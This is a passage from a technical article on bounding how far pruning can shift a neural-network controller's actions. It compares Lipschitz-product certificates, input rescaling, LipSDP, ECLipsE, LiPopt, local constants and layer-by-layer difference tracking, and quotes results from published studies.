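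A different pruning pattern in the same network can give a much tighter certificate. Suppose the biases are large enough to keep every ReLU unit active. If pruning deletes a weight of 0.1 from the same input in all 256 units, the output errors add up to 25.6. The certificate is 105.6, so the looseness falls to √17 ≈ 4.1. If all 4,352 first-layer weights fall by 0.1, both the certificate and the true maximum are 435.2. The certificate is therefore tightest when all the changes move the output in the same direction, and loosest when pruning removes a few isolated weights, which is also when pruning does the least harm.

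### Growth with depth

Deeper networks need a statistical argument. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, study ReLU networks whose weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, where n is the width. Training often starts from similar weights. With this variance, a layer preserves the squared length of its input on average, so its typical gain is 1.

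The spectral norm of a wide square layer of this kind is about 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The gap between 1 and 2.83 has two causes. First, the matrix stretches a typical vector by a factor of √2, but it stretches some vectors by up to about 2√2. Second, ReLU sets about half of the entries to zero, which shortens a typical result by a factor of √2, and the certificate does not account for this shortening.

Suppose an engineer lightly prunes one layer of such a network, which has L weight matrices and no activation on the output. If the deletions are scattered, δW behaves like a random matrix too, and its norm is about twice its typical stretch. Each of the other L − 1 layers contributes 2.83 to the certificate and 1 to the typical deviation, whether it comes before or after the pruned layer. The certificate divided by the typical deviation is then about 2 · 2.83^(L−1):

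| Layers | Certificate / typical deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 45 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 6 | 362 |

Controllers are not square, since they have few inputs and even fewer outputs. In a network with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 6 outputs, whose middle matrix is pruned, the first layer contributes a factor of only 1.78, because a tall, narrow Gaussian matrix stretches all its inputs by similar amounts. The last layer contributes a factor of 10.7, because most of a typical error in 256 dimensions lies in directions that do not affect the six outputs. With the pruned matrix's factor of 2, the overall ratio is 1.78 × 2 × 10.7 ≈ 38, compared with 16 for the square network of the same depth. Each extra hidden layer of 256 units multiplies the ratio by 2.83.

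An engineer can compute a trained weight matrix's contribution to the looseness directly. A matrix W with n columns stretches a random vector by about ‖W‖_F/√n, where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, so the spectral norm ‖W‖ exceeds this typical stretch by a factor of about ‖W‖√n/‖W‖_F. This factor equals √(n/r), where r = ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖² is the stable rank, which roughly counts the directions that the matrix stretches strongly. A square Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about n/4, which gives the factor of 2 above. A trained layer with 256 columns and a stable rank of 10 would give a factor of 5.1.

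In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a trained image classifier. The noise had 10% of the norm of that input. The relative error shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers. They explain this partly by the layer cushion, which measures how close a layer comes to stretching real signals as much as its Frobenius norm permits. Training greatly increased this cushion, especially in the upper layers.

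A larger cushion should make the activation-size factor smaller in trained networks than in random ones, because real signals come closer to the limits in the recursion. It should not reduce the propagation factor, since a pruning error need not point in the same direction as the signal. Arora and colleagues made their measurements on training images with random noise. A pruning error is not random, and at the worst state the later layers may amplify it far more than they amplify noise.

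### From typical states to the worst state

The ratios of 16 and 362 overstate the looseness because they compare the certificate with a typical deviation, while looseness compares it with the largest one. If the deviation at the worst state is five times the typical deviation, a ratio of 16 corresponds to a looseness of 3.2.

How much worse the worst state can be depends on the number of inputs. If the network were linear, the errors from all possible states of a 17-input controller would occupy only 17 of a hidden layer's 256 dimensions. A Gaussian layer chosen independently of those dimensions stretches errors within them by at most about 1.26 times the typical amount. Over all 256 dimensions the maximum is 2 times the typical amount, and the certificate uses this larger factor at every layer.

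This is not yet a proof for real networks, because ReLU bends the set of possible errors. Geuchen and colleagues' upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of deep random networks grew exponentially with depth, which left open whether the constant itself does. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues largely settled the question for wide networks without biases in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025). They showed that, up to a constant factor, the true Lipschitz constant grows only as √(1 + ln h), where h is the number of hidden layers. Going from three hidden layers to six raises this expression by 15% and multiplies the product of norms by about 23. With biases, their upper limit grows as √h, still far slower than the product.

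The theorem shows that a product of norms can grow exponentially while the network's function hardly gets steeper. It does not directly cover a pruned controller, because it concerns altered inputs and random weights and requires very wide layers. For 17 inputs and three hidden layers, the width must exceed about 6,000 times an unspecified constant.

For a particular controller, a search for bad states gives a more direct answer. An engineer picks many starting states, runs both networks on each, and moves each state uphill on the action deviation while keeping it inside the stated set. The largest deviation found, F, is a lower limit on the true maximum, so

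F ≤ true maximum ≤ B,

and the looseness is at most B/F. If the search misses the worst state, F is too small and the certificate appears looser than it is. The error is never in the other direction. F is not a substitute for B, because a better search might find a worse state, but a ratio B/F of 2 shows that no sharper analysis could more than halve the certificate. A ratio of 100 could mean either a loose certificate or a poor search. A second, sharper certificate B′ can tell these apart, because the looseness of B is at least B/B′.

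### Measurements on trained networks

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, then removed 95% of its weights without loss of test accuracy. For one of its outputs, sampling 50,000 inputs showed that the Lipschitz constant was at least 84.2, and a computationally demanding optimisation proved that it was at most 88.3. The product over the layers was 691.5, which is between 7.8 and 8.2 times the true constant. They measured the size of an input change by the largest change in any single coordinate, so their product uses a different matrix norm from the spectral norm.

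In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained policy networks to play the video game Pong from images, under a fixed limit on the Lipschitz constant. They then used gradient ascent to search for the steepest change in each network's output. One design, spectral normalisation, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so the certified limit is the product of norms. Another, the Cayley design, makes each matrix orthogonal, so it stretches all vectors equally. The table gives averages over four training runs.

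| Certified limit | Found, spectral normalisation | Ratio | Found, Cayley | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.14 | 4.4 | 4.56 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 3.6 | 8.99 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.05 | 3.3 | 16.6 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 24.7 | 2.4 | 34.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 42.4 | 2.4 | 47.0 | 2.1 |

The contrast between the two designs at the lower limits fits the account above of how errors propagate. Orthogonal layers have no weak directions in which an error could fade, and with them the product is within 10 to 20% of what the search found. This also suggests that activations need not shrink an error much at the worst state, even though ReLU shortens typical vectors by a factor of √2 in each layer. At higher limits the two designs behave more alike, possibly because the game does not require such a steep policy.

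These ratios probably understate how loose the bound is for ordinary controllers. The spectrally normalised policies were constrained by the product bound during training, and none with a limit of 20 or less learned to win. The search found a Lipschitz constant of at least 738 for an unconstrained network, but Barbara and colleagues list no certified value for comparison.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, examined image classifiers and other networks trained without any such limit. For a classifier with two inputs, they sampled a million points across the whole domain. The steepest slope was 144.2, while the product of norms was 389.1, or 2.7 times as large. The training points alone gave 135.8, so the lower limit was already close to the true maximum without a special search. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier,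 the product exceeded the lower limit by about 40 orders of magnitude, a gap too large for any search to close. On ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family, they searched for steeper inputs by blending the images with the steepest slopes, but this raised the slopes by less than a factor of two.

Khromov and Singh's results also help show whether random weights are a fair model of trained ones. In a fully connected network with 256 hidden units, training raised the lower limit 63-fold and the product 66-fold, so the ratio of the product to the lower limit hardly changed. With 65,536 units, training raised the lower limit 40-fold and the product only 10-fold, which reduced the ratio to a quarter of its initial value.

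All of these measurements concern a network's response to altered inputs. A pruning certificate contains the same product for the layers after the pruned one, so that part of the looseness carries over. The alignment of δW and the limit on the input add further looseness, and both vary with the pruning method and the machine. For a shallow controller, propagation could therefore plausibly loosen the bound by a factor of 2 to 10, but the whole certificate could be much looser.

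### Units and scaling

The limit R on the length of the state depends on the units of measurement, and it multiplies the whole certificate when there are no biases. The cart controller in the first section had a certificate of 0.204 with the pole's angle in radians. If the engineer measures the angle in degrees and rescales its weight to match, the controller gives the same commands, but the angle now ranges up to 45.8 and R rises from 4.08 to 46.0. The certificate becomes 0.05 × 46.0 = 2.30, which is vacuous.

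A single norm treats one unit of every measurement as equally important. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) points out that Lipschitz-constrained policies for humanoid robots have typically had the same limitation, because they use one limit for all directions.

The remedy is to choose the scale of each input deliberately. Let D be a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, one for each input. Then

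‖δW₁ s‖ ≤ ‖δW₁ D‖ · max ‖D⁻¹ s‖,

where the maximum is over the stated set. Every choice of D gives a sound certificate, so an engineer can try several and keep the smallest result. Dividing each of the cart's inputs by its own limit gives 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.283, whatever the original units. Giving the angle a very large entry in D makes its contribution to the length negligible, and the certificate approaches 0.2, the true maximum. If the pruned layer comes later, W₁D takes the place of W₁ in the recursion.

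Hidden ReLU units can also be rescaled. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, changes the norms but not the function. In the two-input controller, a large c for the undisturbed unit lowers the output layer's norm from √2 towards 1. Combined with a suitable scale for s₁, this lowers the certificate from 0.2 to arbitrarily close to 0.1.

When each input j has its own limit ℓ_j, the effect of pruning the first layer is even simpler to bound. The weighted sum in hidden unit i changes by at most Σ_j |δW_ij| ℓ_j, and the Euclidean norm of the vector of these maximum changes is an upper bound on ‖δW₁ s‖. This bound is exact when only one weight is deleted. In the network with 17 inputs and 256 hidden units, it removes the factor of √17 and reduces the looseness from 66 to 16.

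### Normalised and clipped observations

Reinforcement-learning code usually normalises each measurement by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the units and makes the average squared length of the state equal to the number of inputs n, so a typical state has length √n, or about 4.1 for 17 inputs.

Normalisation alone sets no upper limit on the length of the input vector, because a measurement can be any number of standard deviations from its mean. Many training programs therefore clip the normalised values, commonly to ±10. The greatest possible length is then 10√n, or about 41 for 17 inputs, which is ten times the typical length. The clipping range differs between programs, and it gives a value for R only if the software on the machine also clips its inputs.

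This factor of ten is not strictly all looseness. In ReLU networks without biases, multiplying the state by 10 multiplies both networks' actions, and therefore the deviation between them, by 10. The true maximum deviation over the clipped box is therefore ten times the maximum over a box of ±1, and the certificate grows by the same factor. The problem is that the clipped box includes a state in which all 17 measurements are ten standard deviations from their means at once.

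The effect on the certificate's usefulness is the same either way. For the 17-input controller with two hidden layers, the bound goes from 38 times the typical deviation to about 380 times. With six actuators, the bound is vacuous once it reaches 2√6 ≈ 4.9, so the certificate is informative only if pruning typically moves the action by less than about 0.013.

To justify a smaller set, an engineer needs a reason why the machine cannot leave it. Mechanical stops limit joint angles, and a motor's top speed limits how fast a joint can turn. Past data are weaker evidence, because they show only where the machine has been.

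Networks with tanh activations have some built-in protection against large inputs. Because tanh limits each output, a layer of n_j units cannot produce a vector longer than √n_j. The recursion can use whichever is smaller:

r_j = min(‖W_j‖ r_{j−1} + ‖b_j‖, √n_j).

With R = 41, a first layer of norm 2 and no bias, the original recursion bounds the norm of the second layer's input by 82. If the first layer has 256 tanh units, that norm is at most 16, because each unit's output lies between -1 and 1. This tighter bound does not help if the first layer is the pruned one, because the error there depends on the state itself.

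### Measuring from a nominal state

An input vector's length measures its distance from zero, but a machine may operate far from zero. Suppose a drone hovers within 0.5 m of a 10 m altitude, its controller's inputs are not normalised, and pruning deletes a weight of 0.02 on the altitude. The limit on the first-layer error is 0.02 × 10.5 = 0.21, of which 0.2 is a constant offset.

Writing the state as s₀ + e, where s₀ is a nominal state and e is the departure from it, separates the two parts:

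‖δW₁ s‖ ≤ ‖δW₁ s₀‖ + ‖δW₁‖ ‖e‖.

The engineer can remove the offset by subtracting δW₁s₀ from the first layer's bias. The two networks then agree exactly at the nominal state, and the drone's limit falls from 0.21 to 0.01.

The same idea works for a later layer. One run of the original network at s₀ gives the exact vector x_{k−1}(s₀) that enters layer k. If the state stays within a distance R₀ of s₀, then

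‖δW_k x_{k−1}‖ ≤ ‖δW_k x_{k−1}(s₀)‖ + ‖δW_k‖ · ‖W_{k−1}‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · R₀.

The earlier biases no longer need their own terms because the computed vector already includes their effect. The activation no longer has to map zero to zero, so softplus needs no correction. This approach uses a forward pass at one state, which Shamrai's formula does not, and still gives a certificate for the whole set.

### Weighting the change by the data

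Scaling each input separately cannot express correlations, such as two sensors that nearly always agree. An ellipsoid can. Let Σ be a matrix that records how much the inputs vary and how they vary together, and let the stated set contain every s with sᵀΣ⁻¹s ≤ r². Substituting s = Σ^(1/2)z turns this ellipsoid into a ball of radius r. The largest value of ‖δW₁ s‖ over the set is therefore exactly

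r ‖δW₁ Σ^(1/2)‖.

The later layers' norms still add looseness, but alignment and input range together add none at the pruned layer's own output.

This formula can reverse the ranking of two pruning methods. The layer in the first section had weights 1 and 0.5 and two exactly equal inputs. If those inputs are instead sensors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98, deletion alone still gives δW = (0, −0.5), while Optimal Brain Surgeon now gives δW = (0.49, −0.5).

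| | ‖δW‖ | ‖δW Σ^(1/2)‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Deletion with compensation | 0.70 | 0.10 |

By the plain norm, compensation makes the change 40% worse. Over the ellipsoid, it makes it five times better.

Second-order pruning is designed to reduce the data-weighted quantity. Shamrai defines the pruning error of a layer as E = ‖δW X‖_F², where the columns of X are the layer's inputs on N calibration examples. With C = XXᵀ/N, this is the same as N ‖δW C^(1/2)‖_F². The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so choosing Σ = C gives

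r ‖δW C^(1/2)‖ ≤ r √(E/N).

The error that the pruning algorithm has already computed therefore gives a bound over an ellipsoid. Shamrai's theorem uses only ‖δW‖, so it gives two pruned layers with equal ‖δW‖ the same certificate, even if one has a hundred times the pruning error of the other.

How much this helps depends on r. On the calibration data, sᵀC⁻¹s averages exactly n, so r = √n covers typical inputs but not all of them. For a hidden layer, the ellipsoid must contain every activation vector that the stated set of states can produce, which is harder to prove than a limit on the sensors.

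A rare state can require a much larger ellipsoid. If one of the two sensors reads 1 while the other reads −1, the ellipsoid needs r = 10 to include that state. The limit for the compensated layer is then 10 × 0.10 = 1.0, and the actual error at that state is 0.99. The plain norm gives a limit of 0.70 × √2 = 0.99 for the same state, so the ellipsoid loses its advantage if a sensor can fail in this way.

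## How much do better estimates of the Lipschitz constant help?

Rescaling the inputs tightens the certificate at the pruned layer, but the certificate still bounds the error's growth through the later layers by multiplying their norms. Several methods replace such a product with a smaller upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of those layers combined. On networks of about five layers, the reported gains range from a factor of 1.2 to about 6. A controller with two hidden layers may gain nothing, depending on which layer was pruned and how the engineer sets up the calculation.

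### Where a better estimate enters

Pruning layer k divides the network into two parts. Let K_before bound the Lipschitz constant from the state to x_{k−1}, the vector entering layer k, and let K_after bound it from layer k's weighted sums to the action. If the state stays within R₀ of a nominal state s₀, the certificate is

B = K_after · (‖δW_k x_{k−1}(s₀)‖ + ‖δW_k‖ · K_before · R₀).

The Lipschitz-product bound uses the product of the later layers' norms for K_after and the product of the earlier layers' norms for K_before. Any other sound upper bounds can replace these products, but they don't change R₀, so they don't correct for an oversized set of states. They also don't account for poor alignment between δW_k and the signals entering it.

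When pruning changes several layers, the repaired certificate has one such term for each changed layer. One part of each term comes from the pruned network and the other from the original.

A better estimate can help only for a part of the network that has an activation between two matrices. If the middle matrix of a ReLU controller with three weight matrices is pruned, the part after it is an activation followed by W₃. The Lipschitz constant of that part is exactly ‖W₃‖, because all of W₃ acts on the error when every unit is on. The part before the pruned matrix contains only W₁. Most of the methods below would therefore change nothing for the three-layer cart controller, whose second layer was pruned.

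The engineer can get around this by treating δW_k as the last matrix of the first part. The map from s to δW_k x_{k−1}(s) is a small network, and a bound K_δ on its Lipschitz constant replaces ‖δW_k‖ · K_before. This accounts for some of the alignment that the separate norms leave out.

### Why nobody computes the constant exactly

For a ReLU network, the slope at any state depends only on which units are on. If D_ℓ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer ℓ and a 0 for each inactive one, the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

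‖W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁ W₁‖

over the on/off patterns that some state produces. A layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ conceivable patterns. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no method is likely to be both exact and fast on every network.

Their own method, SeqLip, makes two simplifications. It allows every pattern, whether or not a state can produce it, and it handles one activation layer at a time. To separate the layers, it factors each matrix into rotations and stretches, and assigns the square root of each inner matrix's stretches to the activation on either side. Both simplifications can only raise the result, so SeqLip gives a true upper bound if it finds the pattern that gives the largest value in each layer.

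That condition fails in practice because trying every pattern is feasible only for layers of up to about 20 units. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent to search for a good pattern, but the search may miss the best one and return too small a value. They found an error of at most 1% wherever they could check, but a value that may be even 1% too low cannot guarantee the worst case. Latorre and colleagues make the same objection.

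Scaman and Virmaux also estimated how much a better estimate could improve on the product bound. Suppose each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, and these directions are random. The activation can then pass on at most 1/π of the signal from one matrix's strong output direction to the next matrix's strong input direction, which it does by switching off every unit where the two directions have opposite signs. Five matrices have four activations between them, so the product would be π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large. They regard this as the best case, since real matrices have several strong directions and training may align those of adjacent matrices.

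### LipSDP: a proof by matrix inequality

Instead of searching for the worst pattern, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, describe each activation by an inequality that it always satisfies. ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1:

0 ≤ (σ(u) − σ(v)) / (u − v) ≤ 1.

If a unit's input changes by Δv and its output by Δz, this is the same as Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0. For a network with one hidden layer, W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the method multiplies each unit's inequality by a number of its own, at least zero, and adds them up. If T is the diagonal matrix of these multipliers, then √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant whenever

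[ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] ⪯ 0.

The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, and "⪯ 0" means that multiplying the matrix by any vector on both sides never gives a positive number. With the vector (Δx, Δz), the condition becomes

‖W₂Δz‖² + 2ΔzᵀT(W₁Δx − Δz) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖².

The slope inequality ensures that the middle term is never negative, so the change in the output, ‖W₂Δz‖, is at most √ρ‖Δx‖. Finding the multipliers that minimize ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves to its global optimum. Each additional layer adds one row and one column of blocks.

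LipSDP gives the exact Lipschitz constant for the network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which has two hidden units. This function is |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. With T equal to the identity and ρ = 1, multiplying the LipSDP matrix by (Δx, Δz₁, Δz₂) on both sides gives −(Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)². This is never positive, which proves the bound of 1.

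Changing one sign gives max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Its Lipschitz constant is also 1, but LipSDP gives 2. The slope inequalities allow both units to be on at once, which would make the slope 2, even though x and −x are never both positive.

The original paper also contained an error in its tightest variant, which used extra multipliers to couple pairs of units. These multipliers assume that units with the same activation satisfy a joint slope inequality, which is not always true. Suppose the inputs of two ReLU units both rise by 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The input changes are equal, but the output changes differ by 1, which violates the inequality. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a full counterexample, a network shaped like a cosine whose true constant is about 1 but for which the coupled version returns an arbitrarily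 small value, which is not a valid bound.

This also weakens some of the evidence for the method. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the tightest variant almost matched a lower bound on the true constant, but an estimate that can fall below the true constant may be close to a lower bound without being a valid upper bound. The variants with one multiplier per unit or one per layer are sound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts T to diagonal matrices for this reason, while the 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still states the theorem with the original set of multipliers.

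### Methods that use sparsity or check reachability

Latorre and colleagues treat the slope of each hidden unit as a variable between 0 and 1. The steepness of the network is then a polynomial p in these variables, and a number λ is an upper bound if λ − p is never negative. Their method, LiPopt, proves this by writing λ − p as a sum of products of the variables s_i and 1 − s_i with positive coefficients. In the network for |x|, the slope is s₁ − s₂, and

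1 − (s₁ − s₂) = (1 − s₁) + s₂.

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so the slope is at most 1. A linear program finds the coefficients, and allowing products of more variables tightens the bound.

The number of possible products of variables grows quickly with their degree. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 units, there are about 1.5 million products of degree 2 and 930 million of degree 3. Pruning reduces the number needed, because variables only need to appear together if nonzero weights connect them to the same unit in the last hidden layer. On the pruned digit classifier from the previous section, which has two hidden layers, the degree-3 version gave an estimate of 94.6 and the degree-4 version 88.3, compared with 691.5 for the Lipschitz product. A semidefinite relaxation of the same problem gave 98.8, and its running time does not depend on sparsity.

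Only one of the two parts in a pruning certificate comes from the pruned network, so an engineer who uses LiPopt would order the proof so that the larger part is the sparse one. LiPopt's theory requires a differentiable activation, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. Latorre and colleagues measure a change of state by its largest coordinate, which suits a controller with a separate limit on each input.

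Unlike these methods, mixed-integer programming checks whether a state can produce a given pattern. It gives every ReLU a variable that is either 0 or 1, ties it to the state by linear constraints, and searches only the patterns that occur. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x), it would find that exactly one unit is on at any nonzero x, and return 1. Jordan and Dimakis introduced this approach in 2020 as LipMIP, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists it among the exact methods that take exponential time. It is therefore an option for very small controllers, such as policies of a few kilobytes, rather than for layers of 256 units.

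### Splitting the problem by layer

LipSDP solves for all its multipliers at once, and its cost grows with the fourth power of both depth and width, so doubling either makes it about 16 times slower. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, showed that the large matrix inequality is exactly equivalent to a chain of small ones. Starting from M₀ = I, each layer computes

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i,

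where Λ_i is the diagonal matrix of that layer's multipliers and M_i must stay positive definite. The final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_L M_{L−1}⁻¹ W_Lᵀ.

Each M_i describes an ellipsoid that contains every change a unit change in the input can cause at layer i. The product of norms keeps only one length at each layer, as if the possible changes filled a ball. The ellipsoid also shows which directions the earlier layers stretch little, so the next matrix contributes its full norm only if the direction it stretches most is one in which the ellipsoid is long.

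This form suits pruning because replacing W_L with δW_k in the final formula gives K_δ, the bound that takes alignment into account. A starting ellipsoid other than I can represent a scaled or correlated set of states.

The split is exact, but choosing the multipliers layer by layer is not, because the best choice for the next layer may be worse for the whole network. The main ECLipsE algorithm solves a small semidefinite program per layer, and its computation grows only linearly with depth. ECLipsE-Fast needs no optimisation. It uses a single multiplier per layer, 2/σ_i, where σ_i is the largest eigenvalue of W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ. For |x|, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of √2, halfway on a logarithmic scale between the product bound of 2 and the true constant of 1.

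Solvers for semidefinite programs work in finite precision and sometimes return multipliers that slightly violate the inequality. In their follow-up, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) check each result and use a closed-form formula if it fails. This check is necessary for a certificate because multipliers that violate the inequality don't prove a bound.

### How large is the gain?

The follow-up paper compares many methods on the same random networks, each with 5 inputs and 2 outputs. Each entry below is a bound on the Lipschitz constant, with the running time in brackets. The column headings give the number of layers times the number of units per layer. The local methods, which the next subsection explains, bound the constant only within a ball of radius 1 around one input.

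| Method | 5 × 10 | 5 × 60 | 20 × 40 | 70 × 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 21.0 | 2.57 | 5,187 | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| SeqLip, full search | 8.72 (0.5 s) | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| LipSDP, multiplier per unit | 4.94 (1.2 s) | 0.447 (3.8 s) | 3.19 (51 s) | 32,328 (27 min) |
| LipSDP, multiplier per layer | 6.78 (12 s) | 0.616 (2.2 s) | 10.9 (32 s) | 678,056 (7 min) |
| ECLipsE | 6.94 (3.6 s) | 0.538 (6.4 s) | 10.6 (23 s) | 67,676 (13 min) |
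| ECLipsE-Fast | 9.37 (0.002 s) | 0.924 (0.009 s) | 50.8 (0.03 s) | 3.1 × 10⁷ (0.6 s) |
| Local, most accurate | 5.93 (3.6 s) | 0.235 (6.0 s) | 0.170 (32 s) | 4,764 (24 min) |
| Local, closed form | 8.94 (0.01 s) | 0.629 (0.04 s) | 42.8 (0.3 s) | 2.8 × 10⁷ (3.4 s) |

For the largest network, Xu and Sivaranjani had to split LipSDP into blocks of ten layers and multiply the results. SeqLip's full search took more than ten minutes even with 20 units per layer.

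The very large gains in the right-hand columns come from depth, and controllers are rarely that deep. For five-layer networks, LipSDP's bound was 4.3 to 6.4 times smaller than the product bound across the four widths tested. ECLipsE-Fast's bound was 2.2 to 2.8 times smaller and took a few milliseconds to compute.

Even these figures depend heavily on the weights. In the 2024 paper, also on random five-layer networks, LipSDP improved on the product by a factor of only 1.18 to 1.28. For 20 layers of 40 units, the factor was 1.4 in that paper and about 1,600 in the later one. This is most likely because the earlier networks' strong directions were already aligned across layers, as happens when most weights share a sign. The product is then nearly exact, so LipSDP can improve on it only slightly.

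Trained networks are better evidence. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units and a penalty on steep slopes. The product of its norms was 236, while their method gave 60.0 on balls of radius 0.5 around each of 20 test images. The value was the same for all 20, so it is in effect a global bound, 3.9 times tighter than the product. On the Pong policies of Barbara and colleagues, a search had already found slopes within a factor of 1.1 to 4.4 of the bound, so no better estimate could have tightened it by more than that.

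ECLipsE is fast enough to analyze a controller. In the 2024 tests, it took about 28 seconds per layer at 200 units per layer. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the width, so a network with three hidden layers of 256 units should take about four minutes. Very wide networks remain difficult, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes all methods of this family as much less scalable than the product bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), which uses these bounds to study closed loops, notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth and that newer variants are often tighter than ECLipsE-Fast.

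### Local Lipschitz constants

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of inputs, while a local constant only has to hold for pairs within a stated region, where many ReLUs may stay on or stay off throughout.

The two-input controller from the previous section, a = max(0, s₁ + 0.1s₂) + max(0, s₂), has a global constant of about 1.49, which it reaches where both units are on. If the state stays within a ball of radius 0.3 around (0.5, −0.5), s₂ lies between −0.8 and −0.2, so the second unit is always off. The first unit's weighted sum is 0.45 at the centre and changes by at most 0.3 × 1.005 ≈ 0.30, so that unit is always on. Within the ball the controller is therefore a = s₁ + 0.1s₂, and its constant is 1.005.

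The local constant also improves the certificate for deleting the weight 0.1. The greatest length of the state in the ball is 1.007, so the output layer's global constant of √2 gives a certificate of 0.1 × 1.007 × √2 ≈ 0.142. With the second unit off, the layer's local constant is 1, and the certificate falls to 0.101. The true maximum is 0.08. The remaining gap comes from misalignment, since the deleted weight acts only on s₂ but the certificate uses the length of the whole state.

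A local Lipschitz constant in a pruning certificate must hold over a region that contains the weighted sums of the original network, those of the pruned network, and all the points between them. Otherwise, a unit that is off in one network could be on in the other and transmit an error that the certificate does not include.

Xu and Sivaranjani automate the reasoning in the example. They run the network at the centre of the ball. Then, at each layer, they use the bound for the earlier layers to limit how far each unit's weighted sum can move, and narrow the range of slopes accordingly. The method also helps tanh networks, because a unit whose weighted sum stays above 2 has a slope of at most 0.07. Their general rule is correct, but the formula they print for tanh uses the slope at the endpoint nearer zero as the maximum, even when the range contains zero. For a range from −1 to 1 it gives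 0.42, while the true maximum is 1, so using the printed formula could produce an unsound bound.

On a random network with five layers of 128 units, whose product of norms was 67.0, the local bounds were:

| Radius of the ball | Most accurate | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 20.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 15.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.946 | 11.5 |
| 0.008 | 0.304 | 10.9 |
| 0.0016 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

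No valid bound can be lower than the slope at the centre, which was 0.235, so the most accurate version is exact for the smallest ball. The closed form levels off because it always allows a slope of zero, which means it can use the fact that a unit is off but not that it is on.

To certify a whole operating range, an engineer has to cover it with small regions and keep the largest certificate. For a cart's controller with four inputs, dividing each input into ten intervals gives 10,000 regions. At the times measured for five layers of 60 units, the closed form would take about seven minutes for all of them and the most accurate version about 17 hours, which is acceptable for a calculation done once before installation. With 17 inputs, dividing each one in half gives 131,072 regions, and the most accurate version would take about nine days. Halving the inputs would also lower the bound very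 little, because in the table even reducing the radius from 5 to 1 lowers it by only a quarter.

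## Can the difference between the two networks be bounded directly?

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network can amplify any error, including errors that pruning never produces. A more direct approach feeds the same state to the original and pruned networks and bounds the difference between matching units, layer by layer. For a change in the first layer of a shallow controller, this can give the true maximum deviation with very little computation. Tight bounds for deeper networks need methods that take more computation, and the amount rises steeply with the number of units or inputs.

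### Why two separate analyses fail

Verification tools can compute the range of actions that a network produces over a set of states. Subtracting one network's range from the other's gives a sound bound on the difference, but usually a useless one. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the two-input controller from the section on looseness,

a = max(0, s₁ + 0.1s₂) + max(0, s₂),

produces actions from 0 to 2.1. For two identical copies, subtracting the ranges gives an interval from −2.1 to 2.1, although the difference is always zero. Both ranges are exact, so a better range analysis would not help. The trouble is that the subtraction lets one copy see the state (1, 1) while the other sees (−1, −1).

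*ReluDiff* (2020), which introduced a tool for comparing similar networks, uses a pair of identical networks as a test. The Lipschitz-product bound passes it, because every term is zero when the weights are unchanged.

### Tracking the difference through the layers

Let d_ℓ be the difference, pruned minus original, between the two networks' weighted sums in layer ℓ, and let e_ℓ be the difference after the activation. If the biases are unchanged, then

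d_ℓ = δW_ℓ x_{ℓ−1} + Ŵ_ℓ e_{ℓ−1},  e_0 = 0.

The first term is the error that pruning adds in this layer, and the second carries forward the error from earlier layers. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the same recursion to compare compressed networks with their originals.

If a ReLU is on in both networks, e equals d. If it is off in both, e is zero. If it is on in only one, e lies between zero and d.

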